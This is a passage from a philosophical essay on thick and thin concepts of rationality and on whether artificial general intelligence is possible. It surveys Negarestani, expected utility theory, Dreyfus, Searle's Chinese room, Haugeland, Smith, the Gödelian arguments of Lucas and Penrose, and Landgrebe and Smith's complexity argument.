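# Thick and Thin Concepts of Rationality and the Possibility of Artificial General Intelligence

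## What thick and thin rationality mean

Rationality is the capacity to believe and act for good reasons, and philosophers have long disagreed about how much it involves. On a thin concept of rationality, a person or a machine is rational if it predicts well and chooses effective means to whatever goals it has. On a thick concept, it must also, for example, understand what it is doing, exercise judgement, answer to reasons or care whether its beliefs are true. An artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be an artificial system with at least the range of theoretical and practical abilities that humans have. The difference between the two concepts matters to the debate over AGI because a machine can meet the thin standard more easily than the thick one.

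The philosopher Reza Negarestani traces the whole debate to this difference in the last paragraph of "Three Nightmares of the Inductive Mind", a 2017 essay in the journal Glass Bead. He says that pessimists, who deny that AGI is possible or reachable, choose a thick concept that "does not admit of the artificial realization of mind". Their opponents, the inductivist optimists, hold that induction (inference from observed cases to unobserved ones) combined with the pursuit of goals is enough for general intelligence, so AGI is a matter of building better predictors. He says their concept is "so thin that not only is artificial general intelligence inevitable" but it must also arrive as superintelligence, a system that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains. Negarestani considers both concepts impoverished and attributes the two camps' popularity more to the dominance of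 these concepts than to any theoretical or technical achievement.

Negarestani qualifies this claim about why people disagree with "in a sense". He names no pessimists in the paragraph, but he names some optimists in the essay's introduction: the philosopher Rudolf Carnap and his learning machine; Ray Solomonoff and his method of prediction; Marcus Hutter, who equates general intelligence with data compression; and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who proposed a programme for AGI based on probability theory. Whether Negarestani's explanation is right depends on what the optimists and pessimists actually argue.

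In *An Outside View of Ourselves as a Toy Model AGI*, a draft talk, Negarestani applies the same contrast to general intelligence. He says that both sceptics and optimists start from one parochial picture of the human being, tied to a particular biology or form of experience. The sceptics inflate this picture into a fixed measure of mind, while the optimists deflate it until general intelligence is only a larger quantity of the problem-solving found throughout nature. In the essay he objects that a thin concept makes AGI look certain, whereas in the talk he objects that the concept has become too diluted to classify anything. If the talk is right, a machine could satisfy the thin concept without being generally intelligent, and the two camps could agree about everything the machine does and still disagree about whether it is an AGI.

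### Belief, action and expected utility

Epistemic rationality concerns what to believe and how strongly, while practical rationality concerns what to do, intend or desire. Instrumental rationality is a part of practical rationality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) describes a person as instrumentally rational insofar as she adopts suitable means to her ends. In one of its examples, a madman wants above all to start a nuclear war and knows that pressing a certain button will start one. If he intends to press it, his desires, beliefs and intentions fit together perfectly. Whether he has any reason to press it is a separate question. Philosophers who derive reasons from desires have to say that he does, while those who derive reasons from what is valuable can say that he does not.

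The orthodox mathematical theory of choosing means under uncertainty is expected utility theory. A utility is a number that represents how much an agent prefers an outcome. To find the expected utility of an act, one multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability, given the act, and adds up the results:

EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) × U(o)

Here A is the act, o ranges over the outcomes, and P_A(o) is the probability of o if the agent does A. The rational act is the one with the highest total.

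The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates the rule with a walker who thinks that rain has a probability of 0.6. If she takes an umbrella, she will be dry but encumbered in any weather, which has a utility of 5. If she leaves it at home, she will be either wet (0) or dry and unencumbered (10). The expected utility of leaving it is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, which is less than 5, so she should take it. If the utilities were instead 4 for carrying the umbrella, 2 for getting wet and 8 for being dry and unencumbered, she would still rank the outcomes in the same order. But leaving the umbrella would then have an expected utility of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, which is more than 4, so she should leave it.

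The theory does not settle which of these two sets of preferences she ought to have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes its subject as "a minimal account of rationality", which sets aside which desires are appropriate and which beliefs are reasonable.

Researchers in artificial intelligence largely adopted this account. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023) surveyed the field in *(Ir)rationality in AI* and found no single definition of a rational agent. Many of the definitions in use come from economics, philosophy and psychology. According to *Normative and Descriptive Rationality* (2018), the usual one is still the maximisation of expected utility. The computer scientist Stuart Russell distinguished several grades of rationality, from perfect rationality (the most successful behaviour possible given the agent's information) to bounded optimality (the best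 that limited computing resources allow), and all of them centre on maximisation. The 2018 paper objects that when people call someone rational, they ordinarily also have in mind a connection with reasons and justification. That seems right, but the paper's proposal to call pure maximisers "ethical" instead is harder to accept, because the madman with the button is also a maximiser.

### Deduction, induction and abduction

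The epistemic half of the thin concept is good prediction, which inductivists think comes from induction. Philosophers usually recognise two other kinds of inference, deduction and abduction. An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) can illustrate all three. You come down to the kitchen one morning and find a used plate and cup, breadcrumbs, and an empty milk carton on the table.

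If you know that this carton held the only milk in the house, you can deduce that the house has no milk. In a deduction, true premises guarantee a true conclusion. If you have found the table like this after nine of your housemate's last ten late shifts, and he works late again tonight, you can infer by induction that you will probably find the same mess tomorrow. This inference relies on an observed frequency, and it can fail even if every premise is true.

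You may also conclude that somebody got up in the night for a snack and was too tired to clear the table. This is abduction, inference to a hypothesis that would explain the observations. You can accept the hypothesis without having seen the snack or having statistics about kitchens, because it explains the mess in a less contrived way than its rivals, such as a burglar who stopped to eat or a housemate who staged the scene as a joke. Abduction is as fallible as induction. If you then notice a broken window, the burglar becomes a much better explanation.

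The line between induction and abduction is not always clear. Someone who has seen many elephants, all of them grey, may conclude that all elephants are grey either by projecting a frequency or because this would best explain what she has seen. Gilbert Harman treated induction as a special type of abduction. In other cases the difference is plain. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, John Couch Adams and Urbain Leverrier each proposed that an unknown planet was disturbing it, and astronomers soon found Neptune. The hypothesis introduced an object that was not in the record of observations. An inductivist has to hold that a sufficiently good predictor would arrive at such hypotheses too, or could do without them. Negarestani denies that induction alone can do either.

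### Earlier forms of the contrast

The word "thin" was used in the theory of rationality before Negarestani used it. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster distinguished a thin theory of rationality from a broad one. He took the term from a similar usage by the political philosopher John Rawls, as he notes in the opening chapter, *Rationality* (2016) in the reissued edition.

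Elster's thin theory requires only consistency among a person's beliefs, among her desires, and between these and her actions. In *Structural Rationality*, Kiesewetter and Worsnip illustrate inconsistency with someone who believes that he is a great cook, that great cooks never overcook eggs, and that he has overcooked the eggs. The broad theory adds requirements on where beliefs and desires come from. Beliefs should rest on the available evidence, which is a matter of judgement, and desires should be autonomous, meaning the person's own in some suitable sense. Elster admits that autonomy is harder to define. He requires it because of cases like the fox in the fable, who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. People who limit their desires to what they can get may be perfectly consistent, and so rational on the thin theory. The broad theory is needed to assess whether they formed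 those desires rationally.

The broad theory is still modest. Mongin (1991), in *Rational Choice Theory Considered as Psychology and Moral Philosophy*, quotes the passage in which Elster places it between bare consistency and a full theory of the true and the good. On this view, rational beliefs must be more than consistent but need not be true.

Elster and Negarestani draw the line between thin and thick rationality in different places. A person with absurd but consistent beliefs about the shape of the earth is rational in Elster's thin sense, but she would make a poor predictor. An inductivist's machine must fit its beliefs to the evidence, a requirement that Elster assigns to the broad theory. Negarestani's thin concept is therefore thin mainly about goals, and it can be very demanding about beliefs. It is also more demanding than Elster's about choice, at least where it includes maximisation.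 Mongin points out that Elster's thin theory leaves room for Herbert Simon's "satisficing", in which an agent takes an option that is good enough rather than looking for the best.

Elster and Negarestani also use their distinctions differently. Elster applies both the thin and the broad theory to the same people, and departs from the thin one only as far as he has to. Mongin likens this to the method of the sociologist Max Weber, who first tried a simple model of rational conduct and then learned from what it failed to explain. Elster therefore treats thin and broad as stages of one inquiry, whereas Negarestani treats thick and thin as rival starting points that lead to opposite conclusions about machines.

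An older tradition separates reasoning about means from reasoning about ends. In his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume argued that a passion is unreasonable only if it rests on a false belief or leads a person to choose means that will not achieve the end. It is therefore not contrary to reason, he wrote, to "prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of my finger". Philosophers now call the view that instrumental rationality is the only practical kind "Humean", and the view that reason imposes further requirements, such as those of prudence and morality, "Kantian". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy casts doubt on whether Hume himself was a Humean in this sense.

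*Eclipse of Reason* (Horkheimer, 1947) contains an almost complete version of the thin concept. Max Horkheimer, a founder of the Frankfurt School of social theory, described a "subjective reason" that amounts to calculating probabilities to "coordinate the right means with a given end". He contrasted this with the "objective reason" of Plato, Aristotle and the German idealists, who thought that reason could discover which ends were worth having. The decline of objective reason alarmed him. If reason cannot judge ends, he argued, the statement that dictatorship is bad has rational force only for people who do not benefit from dictatorship. Horkheimer was writing about modern society, but his question of whether reason can judge ends is also part of the dispute over AGI. Negarestani's contrast also covers whether one method of inference can replace all the others, which Horkheimer did not discuss.

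A concept of rationality is thick if a being must do or be a great deal to fall under it. This differs from the sense of "thick" in moral philosophy. Moral philosophers, following Bernard Williams, call "cruel" and "courageous" thick because these words both describe and evaluate an action, while "good" and "wrong" evaluate it but describe very little.

### Whether AGI is possible and whether it is likely

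Negarestani's two verdicts are not opposites. The claim that a concept "does not admit" of artificial minds is about what is possible, whereas the claim that AGI is "inevitable" is about what will happen. Refuting the first does not establish the second, since AGI could be possible but very unlikely, perhaps because it would cost too much or because research is heading the wrong way.

A concept of rationality is not enough on its own to show that artificial general intelligence is impossible or inevitable. It specifies what a system would have to do or be to count as rational. A pessimist must also argue that no machine can meet that standard, for instance because no computation amounts to understanding. An optimist who thinks artificial general intelligence is inevitable needs premises about real computers and about people continuing to build them. If the thick concept includes everything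 in the thin one, as Elster's broad theory includes his thin theory, then a proof that no machine could satisfy the thin concept would rule out the thick one too. But a machine that satisfied the thin concept might still not satisfy the thick one.

All four combinations of concept (thick or thin) and verdict (AGI is possible or impossible) have had defenders. Hutter and Negarestani both think AGI is possible, though they disagree about what it takes. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi mention two opponents of this view, John Lucas and Roger Penrose, who argued in 1961 and 1989 that a theorem of the logician Kurt Gödel implies limits on what machines can do. By this theorem, any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic contains a sentence that it can neither prove nor refute. Lucas argued that a human mind can see that such a sentence is true even though the machine cannot prove it. Penrose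 concluded that mathematical understanding is not computation.

| | AGI possible | AGI not possible |
|---|---|---|
| **Thick concept** | Negarestani: general intelligence takes much more than prediction, but an artificial system could have the necessary abilities | Penrose: intelligence requires understanding, and understanding is not computation |
| **Thin concept** | Hutter: general intelligence is a matter of compression and prediction | Lucas: for any machine there is a truth that it cannot prove and a mind can recognise |

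Lucas fits his cell only loosely, because his view of the mind was richer than the thin concept. His argument belongs there because it can be stated entirely in terms of a task the machine fails, with no premise about judgement or care. The disagreement within each row is about what machines can do. In one row it is about whether a computation can ever amount to understanding, and in the other it is about whether Gödel's theorem identifies a task that people can perform and computers cannot.

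## The pessimists' case: rationality requires understanding, judgement and care

Pessimists who hold a thick concept of rationality argue that rationality requires some further thing, X, and that no machine can have X, so no machine can be rational. Candidates for X include a sense of what is relevant, the ability to guess at explanations, a grasp of meaning, judgement, and care about the world.

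The second premise is usually narrower than it looks. "Machine" may mean any artificial thing, only a digital computer running a program, or only the AI of the writer's own time. None of the six best-known writers who argue this way relies on a claim about every artificial thing, and several say outright that an artificial mind is possible. Most of them are hardly pessimists in the sense of denying that AGI is possible or reachable.

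It also matters whether a machine without understanding, judgement or care would fail at anything. A machine with no sense of relevance would presumably make obvious mistakes, but on some views a machine with no grasp of meaning might still do everything that people do. The second machine would then count as an AGI, since AGI is defined by abilities, even if it were not rational in the thick sense.

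### Relevance and the frame problem

AI researchers of the 1950s and 1960s built programs out of explicit symbols and rules for manipulating them, an approach that the philosopher John Haugeland later named "Good Old-Fashioned Artificial Intelligence" (GOFAI). The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus criticized this approach at length in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), drawing on Martin Heidegger's and Maurice Merleau-Ponty's descriptions of how people experience the world while acting in it. Dreyfus argued that people who play chess or follow a conversation do not seem to apply strict rules, but take in the whole situation and "zero in" on the part that matters. A chess master, for example, sees areas of promise and threat on the board before counting out moves.

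In the book's chapter *The Role of the Body in Intelligent Behavior*, Dreyfus noted the irony that computers were doing best at logic and formal languages, which people had thought uniquely human, and worst at abilities that humans share with animals, such as recognising patterns. He suspected that the detached "higher" forms of intelligence depend on the involved "lower" ones.

The frame problem shows what a machine that works by rules is up against. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes raised it in 1969 as a technical problem in logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* explains it with two rules, which one can apply to a robot handling a cup:

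- If someone paints a thing a certain colour, it then has that colour.
- If someone moves a thing to a certain place, it is then in that place.

The robot's database records that the cup is red and that it is in the cupboard. The robot paints the cup blue and then moves it to the table. Anyone watching would conclude that there is now a blue cup on the table. But the program can deduce from the two rules only that the cup is on the table, because they leave open whether moving a cup changes its colour.

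The programmer can close the gap by adding "frame axioms", which list what an action does not change. One axiom would state that a thing keeps its colour when it moves, and another that it keeps its position when someone paints it. But most actions leave most properties unchanged, so M actions and N properties require almost M × N axioms. A robot with 100 actions and 1,000 properties to track would need nearly 100,000.

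It would be shorter to use a general default that an action changes nothing unless there is evidence that it does. This default has to be dropped when there is an exception, such as when the robot moves the cup into a pot of paint. Classical logic cannot express such a default, because a new premise never cancels an old conclusion. Logicians developed other systems that allow exceptions, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy judges the technical problem more or less solved.

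Philosophers took up a wider problem. If a spoon is resting in the cup when the robot moves it, the spoon moves too, and the database is now wrong about the spoon. A robot with nearly human knowledge could not recheck every stored fact each time it turned a motor. Many programs therefore update only the facts that bear directly on the goal, so the robot loses track of the spoon. The philosopher Jerry Fodor asked how the robot could determine that it had revised enough facts, and called this "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking".

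The robot could check only what is relevant, but what is relevant depends on its task. A robot making tea needs to notice that it can now fill the cup, whereas one cleaning the cupboard needs to notice that the shelf is now bare. The robot would need a rule for telling which situation it is in, and that rule would itself have to pick out the relevant features of the situation.

Dreyfus thought that this regress had no end. In his example, a knife means one thing at a dinner table, another in an operating theatre and another in a fight. To interpret the knife, a program must first recognise the context, but it can do so only from features it has already selected as relevant in some broader context. The regress would stop if some things always had the same significance, as a red spot on one stickleback always means mating time to another, but human life seems to contain no such signs. Programmers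 could instead write out the contexts by hand, but since almost any fact can become important in some situation, they would have to make explicit everything they take for granted as human beings. According to Dreyfus, people escape the regress because they are never outside a situation. They carry over the context from the moment before, which their bodies and needs have already shaped.

He allowed that an artificial mind might be possible. He wrote that an artificial nervous system sufficiently like ours, with sense organs and a body, would "no doubt" be intelligent, and he thought that in the long run researchers should look to machines that are not digital. He was criticising the attempt to program a digital computer with ready-made adult intelligence. He described the human way of being in a situation as "unprogrammable in principle using presently conceivable techniques", so his claim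 covered only the techniques conceivable at the time. He left open whether a computer could start out like a child and learn, though he suspected that learning would depend on the same human capacities.

Hubert Dreyfus's opponents now appeal to machine learning. In later work, he and his brother Stuart recognised that neural networks differ from rule-based programs, because a network adjusts its many parameters until it maps situations to actions, and no one has to supply rules from a theory of the subject. *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) accepts the premise that no list of if-then rules could capture a butcher's skill with a knife or a language model's skill with words, but adds that robots acquire such skills by trial and error and by imitation.

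This is a strong reply. Dreyfus himself allowed in 1972 that a digital process could escape the regress if it applied some incredibly complex formalism to raw physical inputs, but nobody had discovered or invented one. A trained neural network is arguably a formalism of that kind, found by the training process rather than written by a programmer.

Dreyfus's successors have revised his objection. *The Metaphysics We Train* (2026) grants that deep learning avoids the problems of relying on rules. A transformer, the type of network behind large language models, turns words into lists of numbers and calculates how relevant one word is to another by multiplying and adding those numbers. The paper objects that the machine computes relevance "rather than *caring* about it". Granting that it computes relevance at all is a large concession, because Dreyfus expected a computer without human needs to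 miss what was relevant. If a transformer finds it by arithmetic, its lack of care has not stopped it. Hoffmann and Patni (2025), in *Embodied AI in Machine Learning*, stay closer to the original objection. They argue that robots powered by current AI are only weakly embodied and inherit some of the problems of GOFAI, though this criticism might not apply to better robots.

### Guessing at explanations

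Abduction raises the problem of relevance again. Someone who finds the kitchen table in a mess could explain it in any number of ways, but considers only two or three. Erik Larson's *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) centres on this ability. In a passage quoted by The Next Web (2021), he writes that people guess which hypotheses are plausible "out of a background of effectively infinite possibilities".

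A review from the Independent Institute reduces the book to the argument that computers do not have human-level intelligence because such intelligence requires abduction, and no one knows how to program abduction. This conclusion is limited to current computers because it depends on what engineers now know. The publisher's summary, as reproduced by LibraryAware, even presents the book as a warning that hype about existing methods will delay "truly humanlike AI". Larson therefore denies human-level intelligence to the AI of his time.

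The reviewer objects that nobody has made clear what abduction is or how people do it. This weakens the first premise, because it is hard to show that intelligence requires something nobody can describe. The second premise is weak because engineers do not have to know how to program an ability if a machine can acquire it in training. Machines learned to recognise faces this way, though nobody knew how to write out the rules. To prove impossibility, Larson would have to show that no training process could produce good guesses.

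### Meaning and the Chinese room

John Searle's argument, the most famous of the group, applies even to a machine that answers everything correctly. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) started from a program by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out of the restaurant without paying. The story does not say whether he ate the hamburger, but a reader will infer that he did not, and a program given general information about restaurants can produce the same answer. Supporters of what Searle called "strong AI" held that the machine literally understood the story and that its program explained how people understand stories.

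Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with three batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. The rules tell him which Chinese symbols to hand out in response to which others, and he identifies the symbols only by their shapes. Without his knowledge, the people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story, the third questions, and the symbols he hands out answers. Even if the rules are so good that nobody could tell his answers from a native speaker's, he does not understand a word of Chinese. A computer running these rules as a program has nothing that he lacks, so it does not understand Chinese either. Searle concluded that symbol manipulation by itself has "only a syntax but no semantics", meaning that it has rules for arranging the symbols but nothing that gives them a meaning.

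The best reply to Searle is that the whole system understands Chinese, and the man in the room is only one part of it, along with the rules, the scratch paper and the stock of symbols. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head, even outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still would not understand Chinese.

This answer assumes that if the man does not understand, no system inside him can. Parts often have properties that the whole lacks (a large man can have a small heart), so the assumption needs a defence. Searle's defence was that the part of the man that handles English knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the part that handles Chinese knows only that one squiggle follows another. But the point in dispute is whether the Chinese system knows more than this. Searle in turn accused his opponents of begging the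 question, since their only reason for thinking that anything in the room understands Chinese is that the answers are good. Both complaints seem logically fair to me, and the thought experiment leaves the dispute open.

Unlike Dreyfus, Searle thought that giving the computer a body would not help. If the man were inside a robot, with some symbols coming from a television camera and others moving the robot's arms and legs, he would still be matching shapes. Simulating a Chinese speaker's brain would not help either, in Searle's view. The man could reproduce the pattern of neuron firings by opening and closing valves in a huge set of water pipes, but neither he nor the pipes would understand Chinese. A simulation copies the form of what the brain does, but Searle thought understanding comes from the brain's causal powers.

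Searle therefore denied that anything could understand solely because it runs the right program, but he accepted that machines could think. He said that people are such machines, and that an artefact could think too if it duplicated the relevant causal powers, perhaps with a different chemistry. He even granted that a digital computer could think, if the term covers anything that can be described as running a program, since brains can be described that way too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes the argument as intended to show that digital computers can never understand language or think, which is a stronger claim than Searle made in his own closing answers.

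Alan Turing had responded to this kind of objection thirty years earlier. In a 1950 paper that Dreyfus quotes at length, Turing proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with hidden players, one of them a machine. Some critics would say that a machine could play well without having thoughts or feelings. Turing replied that nobody can look into other people's minds either, and that we politely assume that everyone thinks.

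Searle replied that the question is what we attribute to other people when we say that they understand, not how we know that they do. He agreed that we would attribute a mind to a robot that behaved like us, but only until we learned that a program accounted for its behaviour. That is a reasonable answer to Turing if the Chinese room has already shown that a program is not enough for understanding. Someone who accepts the systems reply has no reason to stop attributing a mind to the robot.

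Searle's argument is also a weaker objection to AGI than its fame suggests. Searle stipulates that the room answers as well as a native speaker, so an optimist with a thin concept of rationality could accept every step and still expect machines to match people at every task.

### Judgement and care

In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who wrote the early conversational program ELIZA, distinguished deciding from choosing. According to the SSRC's summary of the book, deciding is a computational activity that can in the end be programmed, while choosing is the product of judgement and includes non-mathematical factors such as emotions. Weizenbaum accepted that artificial intelligence may be possible, but he held that computers will always lack compassion and wisdom, and concluded that people should never let them make important decisions.

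The University of St Andrews' *Computer Power and Human Reason* retells a story of Weizenbaum's that shows what worried him. Some scientists wanted to stop the carpet bombing of Vietnam. They thought moral objections were not enough, so they proposed the widespread use of landmines as an alternative. Weizenbaum called the habit of mind behind this the "imperialism of instrumental reason". But the scientists were human beings who could have used judgement and did not, so the story supports his advice about which decisions to delegate better than it supports any limit on machines.

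Haugeland's candidate for X was care. "The trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't give a damn," he wrote in a 1979 essay on natural language. His argument was about what a reader needs to make sense of a text. Lemelin (2025), in *Haugeland's understanding*, sets it out as a series of "holisms", each of which makes the meaning of a part depend on some larger whole. A chess move makes sense only given the rules and the earlier moves, and in conversation any piece of common sense may turn out to matter. The last and deepest is existential holism. As Lancaster University's *The Prospects for AI* explains it, some stories depend on guilt, shame or embarrassment, and only someone with a self that such things can diminish will see the point of those stories. Someone who did not see why an episode was embarrassing could not translate it into good German.

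The translator example makes the argument testable. If a machine without a self translates the story well, then the translation did not require one. Lemelin accepts that language models now meet the sort of challenge that defeated the programs of Haugeland's day, but argues that Haugeland's point applies to them all the more. On this reading, good output is necessary for understanding but does not prove it. Care changes what all the other abilities are, so it is not a further module to add to a finished language system. This reading preserves the claim about understanding but gives up the prediction that a machine without care would translate badly.

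Haugeland's condition applies to any system, natural or artificial, and he complains that computers do not meet it. This leaves open whether a future computer could, and his admirers need not be pessimists about that. An essay in Epoché Magazine (2023) that builds on his work and Heidegger's expresses the hope that "we might make computers give a damn".

Brian Cantwell Smith tied judgement to care in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He called the calculative rationality at which computers excel "reckoning", and in the abstract of a talk, *Reckoning and Judgment*, he applied the term to both older symbolic AI and deep learning. He defined judgement as "dispassionate deliberative thought, grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action". Besides sorting its inputs correctly, a system with judgement takes its representations to be about a world they can misrepresent, and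 it cares whether they are right. On Smith's account, a system cannot even recognise an object as an object unless it can tell appearance from reality and the difference matters to it.

Smith wrote that neither deep learning nor any other approach then proposed would lead to genuine intelligence. His claim was about those methods. He also took seriously the prospect that people would soon have to live alongside "synthetic intelligent creatures", so he can hardly have thought them impossible.

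In *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*, a talk given after Smith's death, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell says that his verdict on judgement "remains true today". She grants that reckoning has since been enough to win gold medals in mathematics competitions and produce complex code. But she argues that language models learn from text in which people have already divided the world into objects, so the models don't do that work themselves. In her view, they can also talk about their beliefs and desires but have no self for which anything is at stake. She presents this last point as her own view and gives no test that would settle it. Experiments can check her other claim, that AI cannot yet deal reliably with situations outside its training.

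### Whether people meet the standard

Many people follow rules without understanding them, judge badly and are careless about the truth. If rationality requires understanding, good judgement and care, these people are not rational either, and the standard seems too high to be a condition of general intelligence. The objection is almost as old as the debate. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, put the heading "Nor Can Dreyfus" directly under "Computers Can't Play Chess".

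This objection works better against some candidates than others. Nearly everyone understands a native language, guesses at explanations and notices what matters in a kitchen, so it has little force against Searle, Larson or Dreyfus. Drew McDermott did apply it to the frame problem, arguing that people also fail to foresee the consequences of what they do, as novice chess players show, so a robot need not foresee them all. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fodor replied that this does not explain how people draw the line between what they consider and what they ignore. People draw that line imperfectly but sensibly, and a robot has to do the same.

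Smith's position is much more open to criticism, because he called judgement the standard to which human thinking "should aspire", and people often fall short of what they aspire to. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Judgment* (2023) calls his conception "highly idealized". According to the essay, it may still be an appropriate standard for intelligence, but it is probably a less clear guide to when to use AI than Smith thought.

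Smith's defenders can answer the charge that people fail his standard by distinguishing having a capacity from using it well. We blame a lazy judge for a careless verdict because she could have done better by her own standards, whereas we don't blame a thermostat for a cold room. This is a good answer, but it means that machines would also need only the capacity for judgement, however poorly they exercised it. Pessimists then have to explain why a person who sometimes judges badly has the capacity and merely neglects it, while a machine that does so lacks it altogether. Smith's explanation is that nothing matters to the machine. If a system can do the same things whether or not anything matters to it, this explanation doesn't count against the possibility of AGI. If it can't, we could look for the difference in the machine's behaviour.

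## Arguments that human-level AI is mathematically or physically out of reach

Some pessimists argue from mathematics rather than from meaning or care. They describe a limit on what computers can do, or can do in a reasonable time, and claim that human intelligence lies beyond it. If such an argument worked, it could rule out human-level AI on future machines as well as present ones. The three main arguments of this kind start from Gödel's theorems about formal systems, the complexity of the brain, and the resources needed to learn from data.

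### Gödel's theorems

A formal system consists of axioms in an exact language and rules for deriving further sentences from them, so that a computer could check any proof. The system is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. In 1931, Gödel published two theorems about such systems. The first, which Lucas and Penrose relied on, is that every consistent system with enough arithmetic is incomplete, meaning that there is some sentence it can neither prove nor refute. The second is that a consistent system with somewhat more arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency.

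To prove the incompleteness of a system F, Gödel constructed a sentence of arithmetic, G, that is true if and only if F has no proof of G. Suppose that F did prove G. One could then check this proof within F and derive that G has a proof, which amounts to the negation of G, so F would be inconsistent. Therefore, if F is consistent, it has no proof of G, and G is true.

Lucas, a philosopher, turned this into an argument about minds:

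1. A machine that does mathematics by following a program produces the theorems of some formal system F.
2. If F is consistent and contains enough arithmetic, the machine cannot prove F's Gödel sentence.
3. A human mathematician can see that this sentence is true.
4. So the mathematician is not that machine, and the same goes for any other machine.

Penrose later developed the argument further. In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) sorts objections to language models by the kind of limit they assert. He puts this argument among claims that no program could match human performance, however much time it had. He adds that Penrose accepts that human thought may be a computation in some sense, but not one that a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) could carry out.

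The weak point in Lucas's argument is the claim that the mathematician can see that G is true. Gödel's reasoning establishes only that *if* F is consistent, then G is true, and F can prove that conditional too. The mathematician can outdo the machine only if she also knows that F is consistent. She may know this about a small, familiar system, but Lucas's argument requires her to know it about a system that can prove everything she could ever prove. The program for such a system might be far too long for anyone to survey.

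No one knows whether human mathematicians are consistent, either. In 1902 Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in the axioms on which Gottlob Frege, a founder of modern logic, had based his account of arithmetic. If a mathematician's beliefs contain a contradiction, then a system that reproduces them is inconsistent. Gödel's theorems don't apply to an inconsistent system, which proves every sentence, including its own Gödel sentence. Lucas answered that people give up a contradiction when they notice it, whereas an inconsistent system goes on to prove everything. People do, but a programmer could also program a machine to withdraw its mistakes. The argument therefore doesn't identify anything that a fallible, self-correcting person can do but a similar machine can't.

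### Putnam's version and Negarestani's restriction

Hilary Putnam helped invent functionalism, the view that a mind is defined by what it does and how its parts are organised, but later rejected it. In *Representation and Reality* (1988), he used Gödel's theorems to argue that no program could capture all the ways people justify their beliefs. If a program did capture them, people using those methods could never prove that the program was correct. According to Negarestani's essay in Glass Bead, Putnam concluded that nobody can turn inductive reasoning into a computation. On this account, either no program can specify how probable each hypothesis is before the evidence comes in, or none can specify which properties one may project from observed cases to unobserved ones.

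Jeff Buechner objected in *Gödel, Putnam, and Functionalism* (2008) that the theorems rule out only proving with mathematical certainty that a description of one's own reasoning is correct, and that people may still have good but weaker grounds for believing it. People might also follow a program even if they could never prove that they do or find out which program it is.

Negarestani accepts that Putnam's argument was too general, and calls Buechner's objections to its scope justified. He keeps the argument only for an artificial agent that has a single way of finding things out, namely computable induction. The restricted version runs roughly as follows:

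1. A purely inductive agent that works by computation is subject to Gödel's theorems.
2. It therefore cannot derive its own Gödel sentence.
3. It has no other way to find out whether that sentence is true.
4. So it cannot establish that its description of its own mind is correct, and the description is arbitrary.

Negarestani also makes this argument in terms of models. A model of a formal system is an interpretation that makes all its axioms true. In the standard model of arithmetic, the numbers are the ordinary 0, 1, 2 and so on, and the Gödel sentence is true. Some non-standard models contain extra "numbers" that come after all the ordinary ones, and in some of these the sentence is false. Negarestani says the agent cannot know which kind of model it inhabits, since the axioms are true in both. It could adopt a stronger system that settles the sentence, but the new system would have a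 Gödel sentence of its own. He thinks a model of intelligence that included deduction and abduction as well as induction would avoid the problem.

The claim that the agent has no other way to find out is especially weak for an inductive agent. "No derivation in F ends in a contradiction" is a generalisation, and every derivation the agent checks is an instance of it. After checking a billion derivations without finding a contradiction, the agent could assign a high probability to F's consistency, and so to the Gödel sentence, just as it would for any other well-tested generalisation. This isn't a proof, but inductivists don't claim to offer one. Negarestani could reply that a good record so far does not justify trust in the next case, which is a serious objection, but it is Hume's problem of induction and is unrelated to Gödel's theorems.

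Adding other methods of inference would not remove the limit either. If a computer also carries out the deduction and abduction, everything the combined agent can prove is again the output of a formal system. If that system is consistent and contains enough arithmetic, it cannot prove its own consistency. The restricted version therefore shows no more than Gödel's second theorem does, and the limit is not specific to induction. Putnam's separate argument that no computable method could learn every computable pattern threatens the inductivists more directly.

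### The brain as a complex system

Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith argue that AGI is impossible in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (second edition, 2025). They compare it to a perpetual motion machine, according to the University at Buffalo's *Routledge publishes book by Barry Smith and Jobst Landgrebe*. The fullest criticism of the first edition is by Smith's colleague at Buffalo, the computer scientist and philosopher William Rapaport. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, reconstructs the argument in steps, which reduce to these:

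1. The human brain is a complex system.
2. It is mathematically impossible to model a complex system well enough to predict its behaviour.
3. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human "neurocognitive system" in software, which requires a predictive model of it.
4. So AGI is impossible.

For Landgrebe and Smith, a complex system has many interacting elements and resists the usual statistical methods. It resists them partly because its behaviour depends on more than the previous one or two steps, and partly because averaging over space and time loses information about it. They hold that no predictive model can fit the data from such a system, and that even an approximation will "deviate exponentially from reality". Turbulence is one of their simplest examples.

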